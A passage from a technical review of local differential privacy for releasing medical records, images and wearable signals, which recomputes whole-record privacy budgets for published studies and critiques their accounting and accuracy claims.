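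Splitting the budget preserves the pairs but adds a great deal of noise. Suppose a recipient wants to estimate the average product of two variables on the −1 to 1 scale, which is used to compute a correlation, and wants the estimate to have a standard deviation of 0.1. In the worst case, splitting requires about 800 million patients at a record-level ε of 1 and 85,000 at ε = 10. At ε = 1, having each patient report two variables, instead of the one that the rule prescribes, would reduce the 800 million to about 12.5 million. At ε = 10, following the rule requires about 13,000 patients. A hospital releasing records for training should therefore not take its sampling rule from a method tuned for averages of single variables.

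Wang and colleagues trained classifiers under local privacy on 4 million census records each from Brazil and Mexico. With ε of 2 or more, one type of linear classifier came close to its non-private accuracy on the Brazilian data. Each person's device computed a gradient from the true record, with the links between its fields intact, and sent a noisy version of the gradient instead of a noisy record. The recipient had to collect gradients from a new group of people at every training step, which a one-off release of records does not allow.

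### Modelling the links between variables

Several methods try to produce a complete row for every patient without splitting the privacy budget. *Frequency Estimation of Correlated Multi-attribute Data under Local Differential Privacy* (Seeam, Zheng and Hu, 2025) describes two. In both, the patient's computer perturbs one randomly chosen variable at the full ε and fills in the rest with fake values. One method draws the fake values uniformly at random, and the other draws them from an outside estimate of how common each value is. The recipient does not learn which value came from the patient.

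Correlated randomised response has two phases. First, a small group of patients releases each of their d variables at ε/d. A group of 10% worked best in tests. Each remaining patient then perturbs one randomly chosen variable at the full ε. The computer fills in each other variable by copying the perturbed value with some probability, and otherwise picks a different value at random. Filling in is post-processing, so the record-level ε stays the same. In simulations with 10,000 people, four variables of ten categories each and a correlation of 0.9, the method's squared error at ε = 1 was more than 90% lower than when ε was split equally across the variables.

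That error concerns how common each value is. Seeam and colleagues did not train a classifier on the rows, and there is reason to doubt that one would learn much from them. They set the copying probability using only the frequencies of the two variables, reasoning that variables with similar frequencies are likely to be positively correlated. But in a hospital where 10% of patients have asthma and 10% have gout, the frequencies match whether or not the same patients have both. A network trained on the filled-in rows would learn a link created by the copying. They also sketch a variant that estimates the joint distribution in the first phase and draws the missing values from it. That would preserve real links if the first group is large enough for them to be detected despite the noise at ε/d.

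Seeam and colleagues also suggest that choosing the variable at random strengthens privacy, so that a patient could perturb it at ln(d(e^ε − 1) + 1) instead of ε. With d = 23 variables and ε = 1, this is 3.7. The claim fails for whole records. A patient whose true record matches the released row in every variable is e^3.7 times as likely to produce that row as a patient whose record matches in none, because this ratio holds whichever variable the computer picked. The paper's experiments gave every method the same ε, so the results do not depend on this claim.

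Ju, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Local Differential Privacy Protection of High-Dimensional Perceptual Data*, model the links between variables after adding noise instead of before. Each person's device applies unary encoding to every variable and, with probability f, replaces each bit with a random one. The server uses these noisy rows to estimate which variables depend on each other and builds a Bayes network, a diagram in which each variable depends on a few others. It then draws artificial records from the network. They tested this on three datasets, including a survey of the daily activities of 21,574 disabled Americans.

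The server's work is post-processing, so only the bit-flipping counts towards the record-level ε, which the paper gives as 2d·ln((1 − f/2)/(f/2)). For 23 variables, this is 9.2 when f = 0.9 and 135 when f = 0.1. Unlike many medical papers, it includes every variable in ε. According to the paper, each added variable also multiplies the number of possible combinations of values, and the procedure may then assign patients to combinations that nobody has.

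Correlations between variables also help an attacker. Creatinine and blood urea nitrogen both rise when the kidneys fail, so two noisy readings reveal more about a patient's kidneys than either does alone. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) accounts for this by looking for the largest budget per variable that keeps the total leakage about any one variable, including leakage through the others, within a limit. In its experiments, these budgets caused much less error than an equal split, and correlations taken from a public dataset gave nearly the same budgets as the true correlations.

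The gain comes partly from a weaker privacy guarantee. If 23 variables were unrelated, each could have the whole ε limit, because none would reveal anything about another. But the ε that bounds an attacker's ability to tell two complete records apart would be 23 times that limit. A hospital could defend this choice if it were concerned only about disclosing single facts, but it should not report the limit as the record's ε.

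### The study of intensive-care records

Sung and colleagues ran the most direct test of a perturbed medical table, using the eICU Collaborative Research Database, a collection of intensive-care records. They predicted whether a patient would die in hospital from the variables behind APACHE, a standard score of how ill an intensive-care patient is. The text of the paper lists 23. Four are yes/no: intubation, ventilation, dialysis and medication. Three are scores for eye, movement and speech responses, and 16 are measurements such as temperature, sodium, glucose and urine output. (A figure legend also mentions white blood cells, which would make 24.)

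They perturbed every variable with the bounded Laplace noise and rounding described in the previous section. The database had 148,532 patients, but only 4,740 (3.2%) remained after they removed everyone with a missing value. Of these, 3,597 survived and 1,143 died. They used 80% of the remaining records for training and 20% for testing, with fivefold cross-validation. They compared six classical methods (decision tree, k-nearest neighbours, support vector machine, logistic regression, naive Bayes and random forest) but did not train a neural network.

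Random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did best, with an accuracy of 0.801 on the true data and 0.757 at ε = 0.1. Predicting survival for every patient would score 0.759, so the perturbed table was of no use for prediction at ε = 0.1. Between 49% and 85% of the entries in its categorical variables were wrong.

Training on the true data improved on the constant answer by only 4.2 percentage points, which leaves little room to see how much noise lowers accuracy. At ε = 10,000, the accuracy was 0.81, slightly higher than on the true data. Noise this small should not help, so differences of about one point are probably due to chance. Accuracy is also a poor measure when three patients in four survive, since a classifier can score well while missing most deaths. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, would have been more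 informative.

Sung and colleagues suggest an ε between 1,000 and 10,000 for their data. They apply the same ε to every variable, without dividing it among the variables or adding up the privacy losses. Under the composition rule, 23 variables at these settings have a record-level ε of 23,000 to 230,000. These totals are calculated from the paper's settings and do not appear in it.

Values of ε this large do not protect the patient. For the glucose reading, ε = 1,000 adds noise with a scale of 0.36 mg/dL, so three in four released readings would round to the patient's exact value. At ε = 10,000, practically all of them would. A relative who knew a few of a patient's test results could find the patient's row immediately.

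At the other end of the range, ε = 0.1 per variable gives a record-level ε of 2.3, so an attacker choosing between two equally likely records can be right at most 91% of the time. This protection is weak, and at the same setting the best classifier did worse than always giving the same answer.

The paper also does not list the outcome, death in hospital, among the variables to perturb. If the hospital released it unaltered, it would have no protection, whatever the ε for the other variables. The paper sensibly suggests publishing ε with the data, but the useful figure would be the ε for the whole record, including the outcome.

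### Later studies of patient tables

Qin and Bai (2026), in *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging*, count ε over the whole record, including the label that the classifier learns to predict. Their experiments split ε equally, so with d variables, each variable and the label get ε/(d + 1). One of their datasets has 2,768 people, eight health variables and a label for diabetes. The table shows average error rates over 500 random splits of the data. "Ordinary training" means one classifier trained directly on the perturbed records, and the last column shows their own method. The flip rates follow from the equal split of ε.

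| Record-level ε | ε for each value | Labels flipped | Error, ordinary training | Error, reversal and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 49.7% | 50.8% | 43.4% |
| 1 | 0.11 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 36.5% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 24.8% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| 1,000 | 111 | practically none | 22.1% | 23.0% |

Their method trains many weak classifiers on small groups of perturbed records, then sends each classifier to other patients. Each patient's device applies the classifier to the patient's true record and reports, through randomised response, whether the prediction was right. If a classifier seems to be wrong more than half the time, the method reverses its answers. It then averages the better classifiers. A patient who checks a classifier uses the whole privacy budget on one bit instead of splitting it nine ways. However, the method needs a second round of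 questions, which a hospital that has already handed over its data cannot offer.

In Qin and Bai's results, the same error of 34.31%, with the same spread, recurs for several different methods between ε = 1 and ε = 10. This would happen if each method predicted "no diabetes" for everyone, since about a third of the people in the dataset have it. Qin and Bai present the results as a clear improvement at small ε, but if so, reversal and averaging only brought a poor classifier up to the level of a constant answer, and no method in the table learned much about diabetes until ε = 1,000. The second dataset, on employees leaving their jobs, has the same pattern, with an error of 34.43%.

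Both medical tables therefore became useful only at an ε that gives almost no privacy, but they were small. Qin and Bai had about 2,200 patients for training, and Sung and colleagues had about 3,800. These studies do not show how useful several hundred thousand records would be at a record-level ε of 10.

*OCT-based optic neuropathy diagnosis using explainable and privacy-preserving machine learning* (Hasan, Phu and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to contradict them. The study used measurements of 811 eyes from optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the layers of the retina. The researchers selected 82 features, such as the thickness of the nerve fibre layer, although their final tool used fewer. At ε = 1, a random forest's AUC fell only from 0.901 to 0.876 for telling damaged optic nerves from healthy ones, and from 0.914 to 0.896 for telling glaucoma from other causes of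 damage.

According to the methods section, the noise was added at the prediction stage, after training on the true measurements, so these figures do not describe a released table. One passage in the results attributes the loss to randomness "added to the input", but splitting a record-level ε of 1 over even ten features would leave 0.1 for each, and the noise required at that level would cause a much larger loss.

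Setting ε = 1 also does not seem to protect the patient whose measurements a doctor enters. Hiding that patient's record with local differential privacy would require adding Laplace noise with a scale of 1 to a predicted probability between 0 and 1. The noisy and original predictions could then have a correlation of at most 0.33, but Hasan and colleagues report 0.94 and 0.95. The noise must have been much smaller, perhaps because they set it to hide one training patient's influence on the prediction. They do not report the sensitivity, so readers cannot tell what ε = 1 protects.

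*Privacy-Preserving Verification of ML Preprocessing via Model Behavior Indicators* (Li, Halimi and colleagues, 2025) describes sharing a noisy table to check how data was prepared, not to train a clinical model. A researcher adds Laplace noise to the training data and gives the noisy copy to an outside checker, who tests whether the researcher cleaned the data as declared before training a model. One experiment used a diabetes dataset from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. At ε = 0.1, the check's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, was still above 75%. This result does not suggest that the same table could train a clinical network, because noticing differences in how models behave is much easier than predicting an illness.

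The wider literature offers little guidance on privacy accounting. Mohammadi and colleagues list no accounting method for Gwon and colleagues' release of electronic health records, which used randomised response and Laplace noise. They also list none for many other studies.

### Ranges, missing values and repeated visits

A hospital can count ε correctly and still leak information when it prepares the table, for example by taking each variable's range from the dataset, as the previous section described. Qin and Bai use two transformations that need only the patient's own record. One passes each value through the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1. The other divides all of a patient's values by the largest of them. The two gave similar accuracy. Tanh would not work on raw clinical units, since glucose readings of 110 and 400 would both come out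 as 1. A hospital would first have to subtract a typical value and divide by a typical spread, taking both from a textbook.

Missing values are harder to handle because the tests a doctor orders reveal information about the patient. A record that contains an HIV viral load almost certainly belongs to someone with HIV, however much noise the hospital adds to the number. If the hospital leaves missing values blank, the release shows exactly which tests each patient had, so it doesn't satisfy local differential privacy for any finite ε.

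Dropping incomplete records, as Sung and colleagues did, does not solve this. Whether a patient appears in the release then depends on the true record, and anyone who knows the rule can infer that every patient in the table had all 23 variables recorded. Dropping these records also discarded 97% of the data and probably skewed the sample toward very ill patients, since they are the ones on whom doctors mostly run a full set of tests.

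Hasan and colleagues filled in missing values with a statistical model fitted to the other patients. That is reasonable when the hospital keeps the table, but in a local release it would make one patient's row depend on other patients' true records, and the row's privacy budget does not account for that dependence.

The hospital can handle missing values in two ways that satisfy local differential privacy. It can replace each blank with a fixed value from a textbook before adding noise, which uses no privacy budget but biases the data towards normal results. Or it can treat "not measured" as information to protect. For a categorical variable, this means adding one more category. For a number, it means releasing a randomised yes/no answer to whether the test took place, along with a noisy value, which is generated from the fixed filler if there was no test. A record of 23 numbers then needs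 46 releases, each with half the budget that a number would otherwise get. If the computer releases only a sample of the variables and picks one that the patient lacks, it must perturb a filler, because skipping the variable would reveal that it was missing.

If a patient with diabetes visits every three months for five years and each visit's record is released at a record-level ε of 1, the total ε reaches 20 by composition. Privacy weakens most for facts that do not change. If each record includes a yes/no entry for diabetes with its own ε of 1, one report is right 73% of the time, but the majority of 20 reports is right 98.5% of the time. Removing the patient number from the records does not restore the guarantee, because a recipient may be able to link the visits in other ways.

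Sampling can make repeated collection riskier. *On the Risks of Collecting Multidimensional Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) studied sampling in which each person reports one variable at the full ε and the recipient knows which one. When a collector surveyed the same people several times at values of ε common in industry, their answers built up into profiles that an attacker could use to re-identify them.

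Dividing a fixed budget over all the visits is a poor remedy. Wang and colleagues showed this for people who contribute several times to the training of one model. If each person contributes m times and the total ε stays fixed, each contribution has m times as much noise, and averaging it away takes m² times as many contributions. Each person supplies only m times as many, so repetition makes the result worse. The same arithmetic applies to hospital visits. For the average of a stable measurement, 20 visits at ε = 0.05 each give about 20 times the variance of one visit at ε = 1.

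It is better for a hospital to release one record per patient, either a visit chosen at random or a summary of all the patient's visits. If it must release every visit, it can add noise to a permanent fact such as blood group once and repeat the same noisy value each time, which doesn't increase the total privacy loss. This does not work for a diagnosis that may change, because drawing new noise when it changes could reveal the date of the change.

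## Adding noise to medical images and sensor signals

Splitting a privacy budget across the 23 variables of an intensive-care record already leaves little for each, and a medical image has thousands of times as many values. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels is stored as 65,536 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and an ε for the whole image has to cover all of them.

### The noise a whole image needs

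Suppose an image has 65,536 pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Local differential privacy must hold for any two possible images, and the two that differ most are all black and all white. They differ by 1 at every pixel, so the sensitivity is 65,536. At ε = 1, Laplace noise therefore needs a scale of 65,536, although no pixel value exceeds 1. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the general formula for this scale, (k − 1)nc/ε, for an image with k brightness levels, n pixels and c colour channels.

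Much less Gaussian noise is needed, because its standard deviation depends on the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of 65,536, or 256. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula gives a standard deviation of about 1,240, compared with 92,700 for the Laplace noise. This is still more than a thousand times the range of a pixel. Even the average brightness of all 65,536 noisy pixels has a standard error of 4.8, and a recipient guessing whether the original was all black or all white would be right 54% of the time. A colour photograph, with three values per pixel, needs three times the Laplace scale or 1.7 times the Gaussian standard deviation.

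### The 2020 benchmark on X-rays and retinal photographs

Singh, Sikka and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Residual Networks for Medical Imagery*, added far less noise than this. They used about 5,800 chest X-rays to detect pneumonia, and about 3,600 photographs of the retina that a clinician had graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. They resized the images to 256 by 256 pixels, scaled the brightness to a maximum of 1, and made three noisy copies of each dataset by adding Laplace noise of scale 1, 2 or 4 to the pixels.

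Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each copy. This is an 18-layer image network with about 11 million weights, pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs. Without noise, it correctly classified 99.76% of the training X-rays and 90.22% of the test X-rays, compared with 98.39% and 80.21% for the retinal photographs. As the noise scale rose from 1 to 4, training accuracy fell sharply but test accuracy hardly changed, and in some runs it was higher than training accuracy. They suggest that the noise makes the training images harder to learn from, while the test images are easier to read. That explanation makes sense only if the test images had little or no noise.

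The small loss is less surprising once the privacy losses are added up. The paper reports only the noise scales. The benchmark takes the sensitivity to be 1, the range of a single pixel, so noise of scale 1 gives ε = 1 per pixel. By composition, the total ε for a one-channel image is 65,536 at scale 1, 32,768 at scale 2 and 16,384 at scale 4. If the retinal photographs kept their three colour channels, with separate noise on each, their totals are three times as high.

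At scale 1, the noise on a pixel has a standard deviation of 1.41, more than the whole range from black to white, so one noisy pixel is almost useless. But the average of a 16-by-16 patch has an error of only 0.09, and the early layers of an image network combine neighbouring pixels similarly. The coarse picture is still recognisable at scale 4, where the error is 0.35 for a 16-by-16 patch and 0.18 for a 32-by-32 patch.

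Enough information also survives the noise for an attacker to tell images apart. Suppose two X-rays differ by a tenth of the brightness range at every pixel, which is much less than the worst case. At noise scale 4, the noisiest setting in the benchmark, an attacker who has both originals and compares them pixel by pixel with a noisy copy of one will identify the right original about 99.9% of the time. At scale 1, a mistake is practically impossible.

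Singh and colleagues found that the noisy images did not always give the visual privacy they expected. They also warned of security breaches if someone sends an image with its sensitive features intact to a trained network for a prediction.

The test accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the best result from 50 epochs (passes through the training data), chosen by test score. The bias is probably larger for the noisy copies, where accuracy is likely to vary more from one epoch to the next. The benchmark also included DP-SGD with noise scales of 1, 2 and 4, and the pattern was the same. Equal noise scales do not imply equal privacy, though, because the ε of DP-SGD covers a whole image and depends on the clipping limit, the group size and the number of steps.

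### Averaging over grid cells

A hospital can reduce the noise by releasing fewer values. Fan (2018), in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, divides an image into square cells, averages the pixels in each cell, adds Laplace noise to the averages and clips the results to the brightness range.

The next table gives the noise each average needs for a 256-by-256 image with pixels between 0 and 1, at a whole-image ε of 1. The Gaussian column uses δ = 10⁻⁵.

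| Cell size in pixels | Values released | Laplace scale | Gaussian standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 65,536 | 65,536 | 1,240 |
| 8 × 8 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 155 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 256 | 78 |
| 64 × 64 | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| 256 × 256 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |

Even a picture of 16 squares, too coarse to show a lung, needs noise 16 times as wide as its brightness range.

Fan keeps images usable by protecting only part of each one. Two images count as neighbours if they differ in at most m pixels, and the Laplace scale for cells of b by b pixels is 255m/(b²ε) for brightness values from 0 to 255. This is meant to hide one object in a scene, such as a pedestrian who takes up roughly 360 pixels of a street view. The default settings are ε = 0.5, m = 16 and b = 16, which give a scale of about 32 grey levels. The method suits street scenes better than chest X-rays, where the whole image belongs to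 one patient. Two 256-by-256 images can differ in all 4,096 groups of 16 pixels, so at the default settings the whole-image ε is 2,048.

Fan tested the method against a neural network trained to recognise people from their pixelized faces. The dataset had 400 photographs of 40 people, with eight photographs of each person used to train the attack and two to test it. With plain pixelization in 16-pixel cells, the attack identified the right person 96.25% of the time. With noise, the rate fell to 77.5% at ε = 1, 43.75% at ε = 0.5 and 3.75% at ε = 0.1, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The photographs have 92 by 112 pixels, so the corresponding whole-image values of ε are 644, 322 and 64. Even a whole-image ε of 64 gives no meaningful formal guarantee, although this particular attack failed at that setting.

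A low attack rate can also mean that nobody can learn anything from the images. Fan ran the same attack on handwritten digits, where the task was to identify the digit, just as an honest user would want a classifier to do. The attack correctly identified 52.13% of the plain pixelized digits and 22.95% of the noisy ones at ε = 1, compared with 10% for guessing. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, observe that Fan's method and several like it were evaluated mainly for resistance to re-identification and not for classification accuracy. These studies therefore provide little evidence about training a diagnostic network.

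A later variant, *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (2025), adapts the method to different regions of an image. In any such scheme, if the true image determines where the small cells go, the layout reveals something about the patient, so choosing it must use part of the privacy budget.

### Noise on transform coefficients

The other way to shrink an image is to rewrite it as a sum of wave patterns, from broad, smooth ones to fine ripples, each weighted by a coefficient. The Fourier transform and the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG files use, both do this. A few low-frequency coefficients usually hold most of the visible structure.

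Rewriting the image as DCT coefficients reduces the noise only if the hospital discards some of them. As *PPFL-RDSN* (2025) notes, the DCT preserves distances between images, so the sensitivity for Gaussian noise stays the same. If the hospital keeps 256 of the 65,536 coefficients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1,240 to each, converting them back to an image leaves noise of about 78 on a typical pixel, the same as for a grid of 256 cells.

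The choice of coefficients must not leak private information either. A fixed rule, such as keeping the 256 lowest frequencies, uses no privacy budget. *Facial image publication with differential privacy* (2018) chooses Fourier coefficients to suit each image, which uses some of the budget. It does this with the exponential mechanism, which chooses at random but favours options with better scores, and then adds Laplace noise to the chosen coefficients. Keeping more coefficients loses less of the image but adds more noise, so the method tries to balance the two errors.

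Some transform methods add noise to only part of the image. *PPFL-RDSN* keeps the low-frequency coefficients, which capture the global structure, and adds noise only to the high-frequency ones. It correctly notes that a threshold fixed in advance uses no privacy budget. But the low-frequency coefficients come from the true image, so if they are released unaltered, anyone can tell apart two patients whose coarse images differ. In that case, the paper's total ε of about 3 can apply only to the fine detail.

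The same weakness affects a method that Reilly and Fan rated highly in *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits an image into patterns specific to that image, each with a strength called a singular value. The method adds noise to the largest few singular values but not to the patterns, then rebuilds the image from both. It satisfies a relaxed guarantee called metric privacy, which limits the probability ratio for two images to e^(εd), where d is the distance between their sets of singular values. Similar images are therefore hard to tell apart, but very different ones may not be.

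In their tests on the same 40 faces, the attack's success rate against the singular value method stayed between 56% and 63% for every ε from 0.1 to 10, while against grid averaging it rose from 10% to 81%. On 2,400 photographs of eyes, eye-tracking software detected the pupil with confidence in 79% of images protected by the singular value method at ε = 0.5, compared with 43% for grid averaging. Both results would be expected if the unprotected patterns carry much of the information.

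Reilly and Fan also tested a method called Snow, which turns a random share of the pixels grey and leaves the others unchanged. Its guarantee has ε = 0 and a δ equal to the share of unchanged pixels, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 in the tests. At δ = 0.8, 10% of the released eye images matched their owner's stored iris pattern. After a filter replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, 77% matched. The filter is post-processing, which cannot weaken a differential privacy guarantee, so the guarantee was already too weak to prevent these matches.

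### Randomising the bits of each pixel

Cao, Li and He (2026), in *LDP-Slicing*, keep all the pixels and apply randomised response to their bits. A computer stores the brightness of a pixel as eight bits, and the first bit alone says whether the pixel is in the brighter or the darker half of the range. Their method works in four steps:

1. Remove the coarse brightness from each block of two by two pixels, so that people find the image harder to recognise.
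2. Write each pixel in binary, which gives eight bits for a greyscale image and 24 for a colour one.
3. Flip each bit at random, with a larger share of ε for the bits that matter more.
4. Put the bits back together into an ordinary image.

Each bit's share of the privacy budget is proportional to the square root of its importance, and each bit is twice as important as the one below it. For a greyscale pixel at ε = 1, the top bit gets 0.31 and stays correct 58% of the time. The lowest bit gets 0.03 and stays correct about half the time.

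Cao and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on 224-by-224-pixel chest X-rays from the same source that Singh and colleagues used. Accuracy ranged from 76.60% at ε = 1 to 93.43% at the largest privacy budget. They do not report the share of pneumonia cases in the test set, so it is unclear how much better 76.60% is than giving every image the same label.

These values of ε are all per pixel. An X-ray of this size has 50,176 pixels, so ε = 1 per pixel adds up to ε = 50,176 for the whole image. Even the per-pixel values are too low, because removing the coarse brightness makes four released pixels depend on each original one. The privacy loss from changing one original pixel can therefore be up to four times the stated ε. The paper concedes that adding up the pixels gives only a loose guarantee for the image, but argues that independent noise on every bit breaks up the contours and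 textures that identify a person.

Its own results cast doubt on this. On one standard set of face photographs, a recognition network trained on perturbed images was 99.75% accurate at ε = 20, compared with 99.77% for unaltered images. In the paper's linking attack, another network did barely better than chance at matching a perturbed face to a clean public photograph. But an attacker can perturb the public photograph in the same way and give both images to the recognition network, so the linking attack's low success is weak evidence that the images are protected.

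The comparison with DP-SGD has a similar flaw. Cao and colleagues report higher accuracy than DP-SGD on everyday images of 32 by 32 pixels at every ε up to 12. But their ε covers a single pixel, while DP-SGD's covers the whole image, so at ε = 12 their method's total for an image is 12,288.

*Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain* (2022) removes the average brightness, adds noise to the remaining DCT coefficients and uses the recognition network's performance to learn how to divide the privacy budget among them. Cao and colleagues convert this competing method's average ε of 0.5 per coefficient to as much as 94.5 per pixel, compared with 20 for their own method.

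The next table converts the published settings to whole-image totals by composition.

| Method | What the published setting covers | Published ε | ε for a whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise on pixels (Singh and colleagues) | One pixel | 0.25 to 1 (from the noise scales) | 16,384 to 65,536 |
| Noisy grid averages (Fan) | Any 16 pixels | 0.1 to 1 | 64 to 644 |
| Noisy DCT coefficients (2022) | One coefficient | 0.5 on average | About 1.2 million |
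| Randomised bits, X-rays (Cao and colleagues) | One pixel | 1 and above | 50,176 and above |

None of these totals limits what an attacker can learn from the whole image. Fan's experiment showed that the noise still makes some attacks harder, but the evidence for this comes only from attacks people have tried.

### Choosing a unit larger than the pixel

*Picture the Epsilon* (2026) defines privacy over people instead of pixels. Its mechanism takes a person's identity, draws one of that person's images and releases a transformed version. For any two people, the probabilities of any given output must be within a factor of e^ε of each other. This is much closer than pixel-level privacy to what a patient might understand by "nobody can tell the image is mine". But the definition doesn't require hiding the difference between scans of the same patient taken before and after a tumour appeared.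 The paper's sample-based test bounds ε with statistical confidence only if the images are independent draws from the same distribution.

Studies that add noise during training also have to choose the unit that the privacy guarantee covers. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) used DP-SGD on 110,525 chest X-rays from 67,205 patients, with ε below 10, and states that the guarantee applies per image, not per patient. An ε of 8 for a whole image is a far stronger guarantee than an ε of 1 per pixel, even though a larger ε means weaker privacy when the unit is the same.

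Every method here works better when it releases fewer values. Releasing noisy features that a neural network computes from an image, instead of the image itself, reduces the number further. Other methods scramble the image without a privacy proof, so their protection cannot be expressed as an ε.

### Wearable and bedside signals

Readings taken a few seconds apart by a heart-rate monitor or smartwatch are nearly the same. If noise is drawn separately for each reading, a recipient can average the noise away, as with repeated hospital visits.

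Suppose a monitor reports a heart rate between 30 and 220 beats per minute every second, and the hospital adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to each reading. The noise has a standard deviation of 269 beats per minute, which makes any single reading useless. But if the heart rate is steady, the average of an hour's 3,600 readings has a standard error of 4.5 beats per minute, so a recipient can easily tell a patient whose heart rate was 140 for the hour from one whose rate was 70. Under composition, the privacy losses add up to a total ε of 3,600 for the hour. To protect the whole hour at ε = 1, each reading would need noise with a scale of 684,000 beats per minute.

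It is also possible to infer one sensor's signal partly from another's, as with related blood tests. An electrocardiogram and a fingertip oxygen sensor both record the pulse, so strong noise on one does little to hide the pulse if the other has weak noise.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Graph-Calibrated Differential Privacy for Correlated IoT Sensing Streams*, explain that a privacy guarantee for connected sensors (the Internet of Things, or IoT) may cover one reading at one moment when the secret is a condition that shows in thousands of readings. The differential privacy inequality still holds when readings are correlated, because it does not assume that they are independent.

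Their method divides the budget unevenly, according to how strongly the sensing components are related:

1. From public data, calculate the correlation between each pair of components, both at the same moment and at lags of up to three steps.
2. Link the pairs whose correlation exceeds a threshold, with at most five links per component. The result is the graph in the method's name.
3. Give each component an exposure score, which is higher if it has many strong links.
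4. Divide the total ε among the released values. A value gets less if its component is exposed or its sensitivity is high, and more if the prediction task depends on it.
5. Add Laplace noise to each value according to its share.

The shares add up to the stated ε, and the noise for each value is scaled to at least its proven sensitivity. A poor graph can therefore waste privacy budget without violating the guarantee.

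Chen and Chen tested this on two physical activity datasets, one with six activities recorded by a smartphone and the other with 18 recorded by a smartphone and a smartwatch. The F1 scores in the table measure how well a classifier recognised the activity, and the AUC figures measure how well a fixed attack guessed a protected attribute. Each figure is an average over ten draws of noise.

| Dataset | ε | F1, equal split | F1, graph method | Attack AUC, equal split | Attack AUC, graph method |
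|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone, 6 activities | 0.2 | 72.8% | 82.1% | 0.641 | 0.571 |
| | 1 | 86.9% | 92.3% | 0.712 | 0.603 |
| | 4 | 92.4% | 94.4% | 0.781 | 0.661 |
| Phone and watch, 18 activities | 0.2 | 54.9% | 65.2% | 0.672 | 0.582 |
| | 1 | 68.4% | 75.8% | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| | 4 | 74.8% | 78.2% | 0.817 | 0.692 |

The graph method was better on both measures at every ε, and its F1 advantage was largest when ε was small. The exposure scores account for part of the lower attack success. When Chen and Chen removed them at ε = 1, the attack's AUC on the smartphone data rose from 0.603 to 0.641, and F1 fell from 92.3% to 90.4%.

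These accuracies do not carry over to a hospital that wants to release perturbed signals. The method is a central release, not a local one. Chen and Chen state that none of the guarantees covers a whole user or device. The protected unit is one feature in one short time window for the smartphone data, and one sensor axis in one window for the watch data.

The paper also does not state how many values each release contained. The smartphone dataset has 561 features per window. Splitting ε = 1 equally among them would add noise with a scale 561 times each feature's range, and no classifier could then reach an F1 of 86.9%. Each release probably contained far fewer features, or the noise was much lighter.

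Chen and Chen built the graph from data they treated as public. A hospital with no such data would have to estimate the correlations from its own patients' data and use part of the privacy budget to do so. Twenty signals form 190 pairs, and under the paper's general bound each correlation, a number between 0 and 1, would need Laplace noise with a scale of 190 divided by the budget for this step. Chen and Chen list this use of the budget as a limitation but did not measure its effect on accuracy.

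Other published figures for sensor data are hard to compare. Among the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, accuracy fell from 88% to 75% at ε = 2 on one time-series task, but only from 99.3% to 98.7% at ε = 1 on another that used brain-wave and other sensor data. Their table does not show whether each ε covers a reading, a window of readings or a patient.

Protecting a whole user would mean treating all of that person's readings as one unit, which Chen and Chen note generally raises the sensitivity. As with repeated visits, a hospital making a local release would do better to perturb a short summary of each patient's signal, such as the average heart rate over the stay and the longest time it remained above 120.

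## Adding noise to features computed by a neural network

A neural network can reduce an image to fewer values than a grid of averages does, while keeping more of the information needed for a diagnosis. Its early layers turn the 65,536 pixels of an X-ray into a list of perhaps only 512 numbers, called an embedding. The hospital runs these layers on its own computers, adds noise to the embedding and sends out only the noisy version. The recipient trains the remaining layers to predict diagnoses from the noisy embeddings.

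The embedding needs noise because it still describes the patient. In *Sanitizing Sentence Embeddings (and Labels) for Local Differential Privacy*, Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to predict a film's genre from the embedding of a review, although nobody had designed the embedding to reveal genre. The classifier was right 66% of the time without noise, but with noise it predicted "action" for every review.

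### Why the first layers must be fixed in advance

The first layers of the network compute an embedding f(x) of each record x, and a mechanism M adds noise to it. If M satisfies the ε limit for any two embeddings, it satisfies the limit for f(x) and f(x′), whatever the records x and x′ are. The original records therefore have the same guarantee, provided that f does not depend on the patients in the release.

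That condition fails if the hospital trains the first layers on the same patients. Changing one patient's record would then change the weights, and therefore the noisy embedding of every other patient. Anyone who later uses the network on new patients also needs those layers, so the hospital would have to release weights computed from true records. The hospital can avoid the problem by using random weights or a network that someone else trained on public images. It can also train the first layers with DP-SGD and add the ε of that training to each patient's total.

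The recipient cannot refine the first layers from noisy embeddings alone, because updating a weight requires the exact values that enter its layer, and those stay with the hospital. In the system that Du and colleagues describe, the server sends users the latest first layers at every training step, and users compute and perturb their embeddings again, so training for k passes through the data multiplies each person's ε by k. The server also updates the weights that come before the noise, which would require users to send more than their noisy embeddings. The paper's privacy accounting does not include that extra information.

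### The noise a 512-value embedding needs

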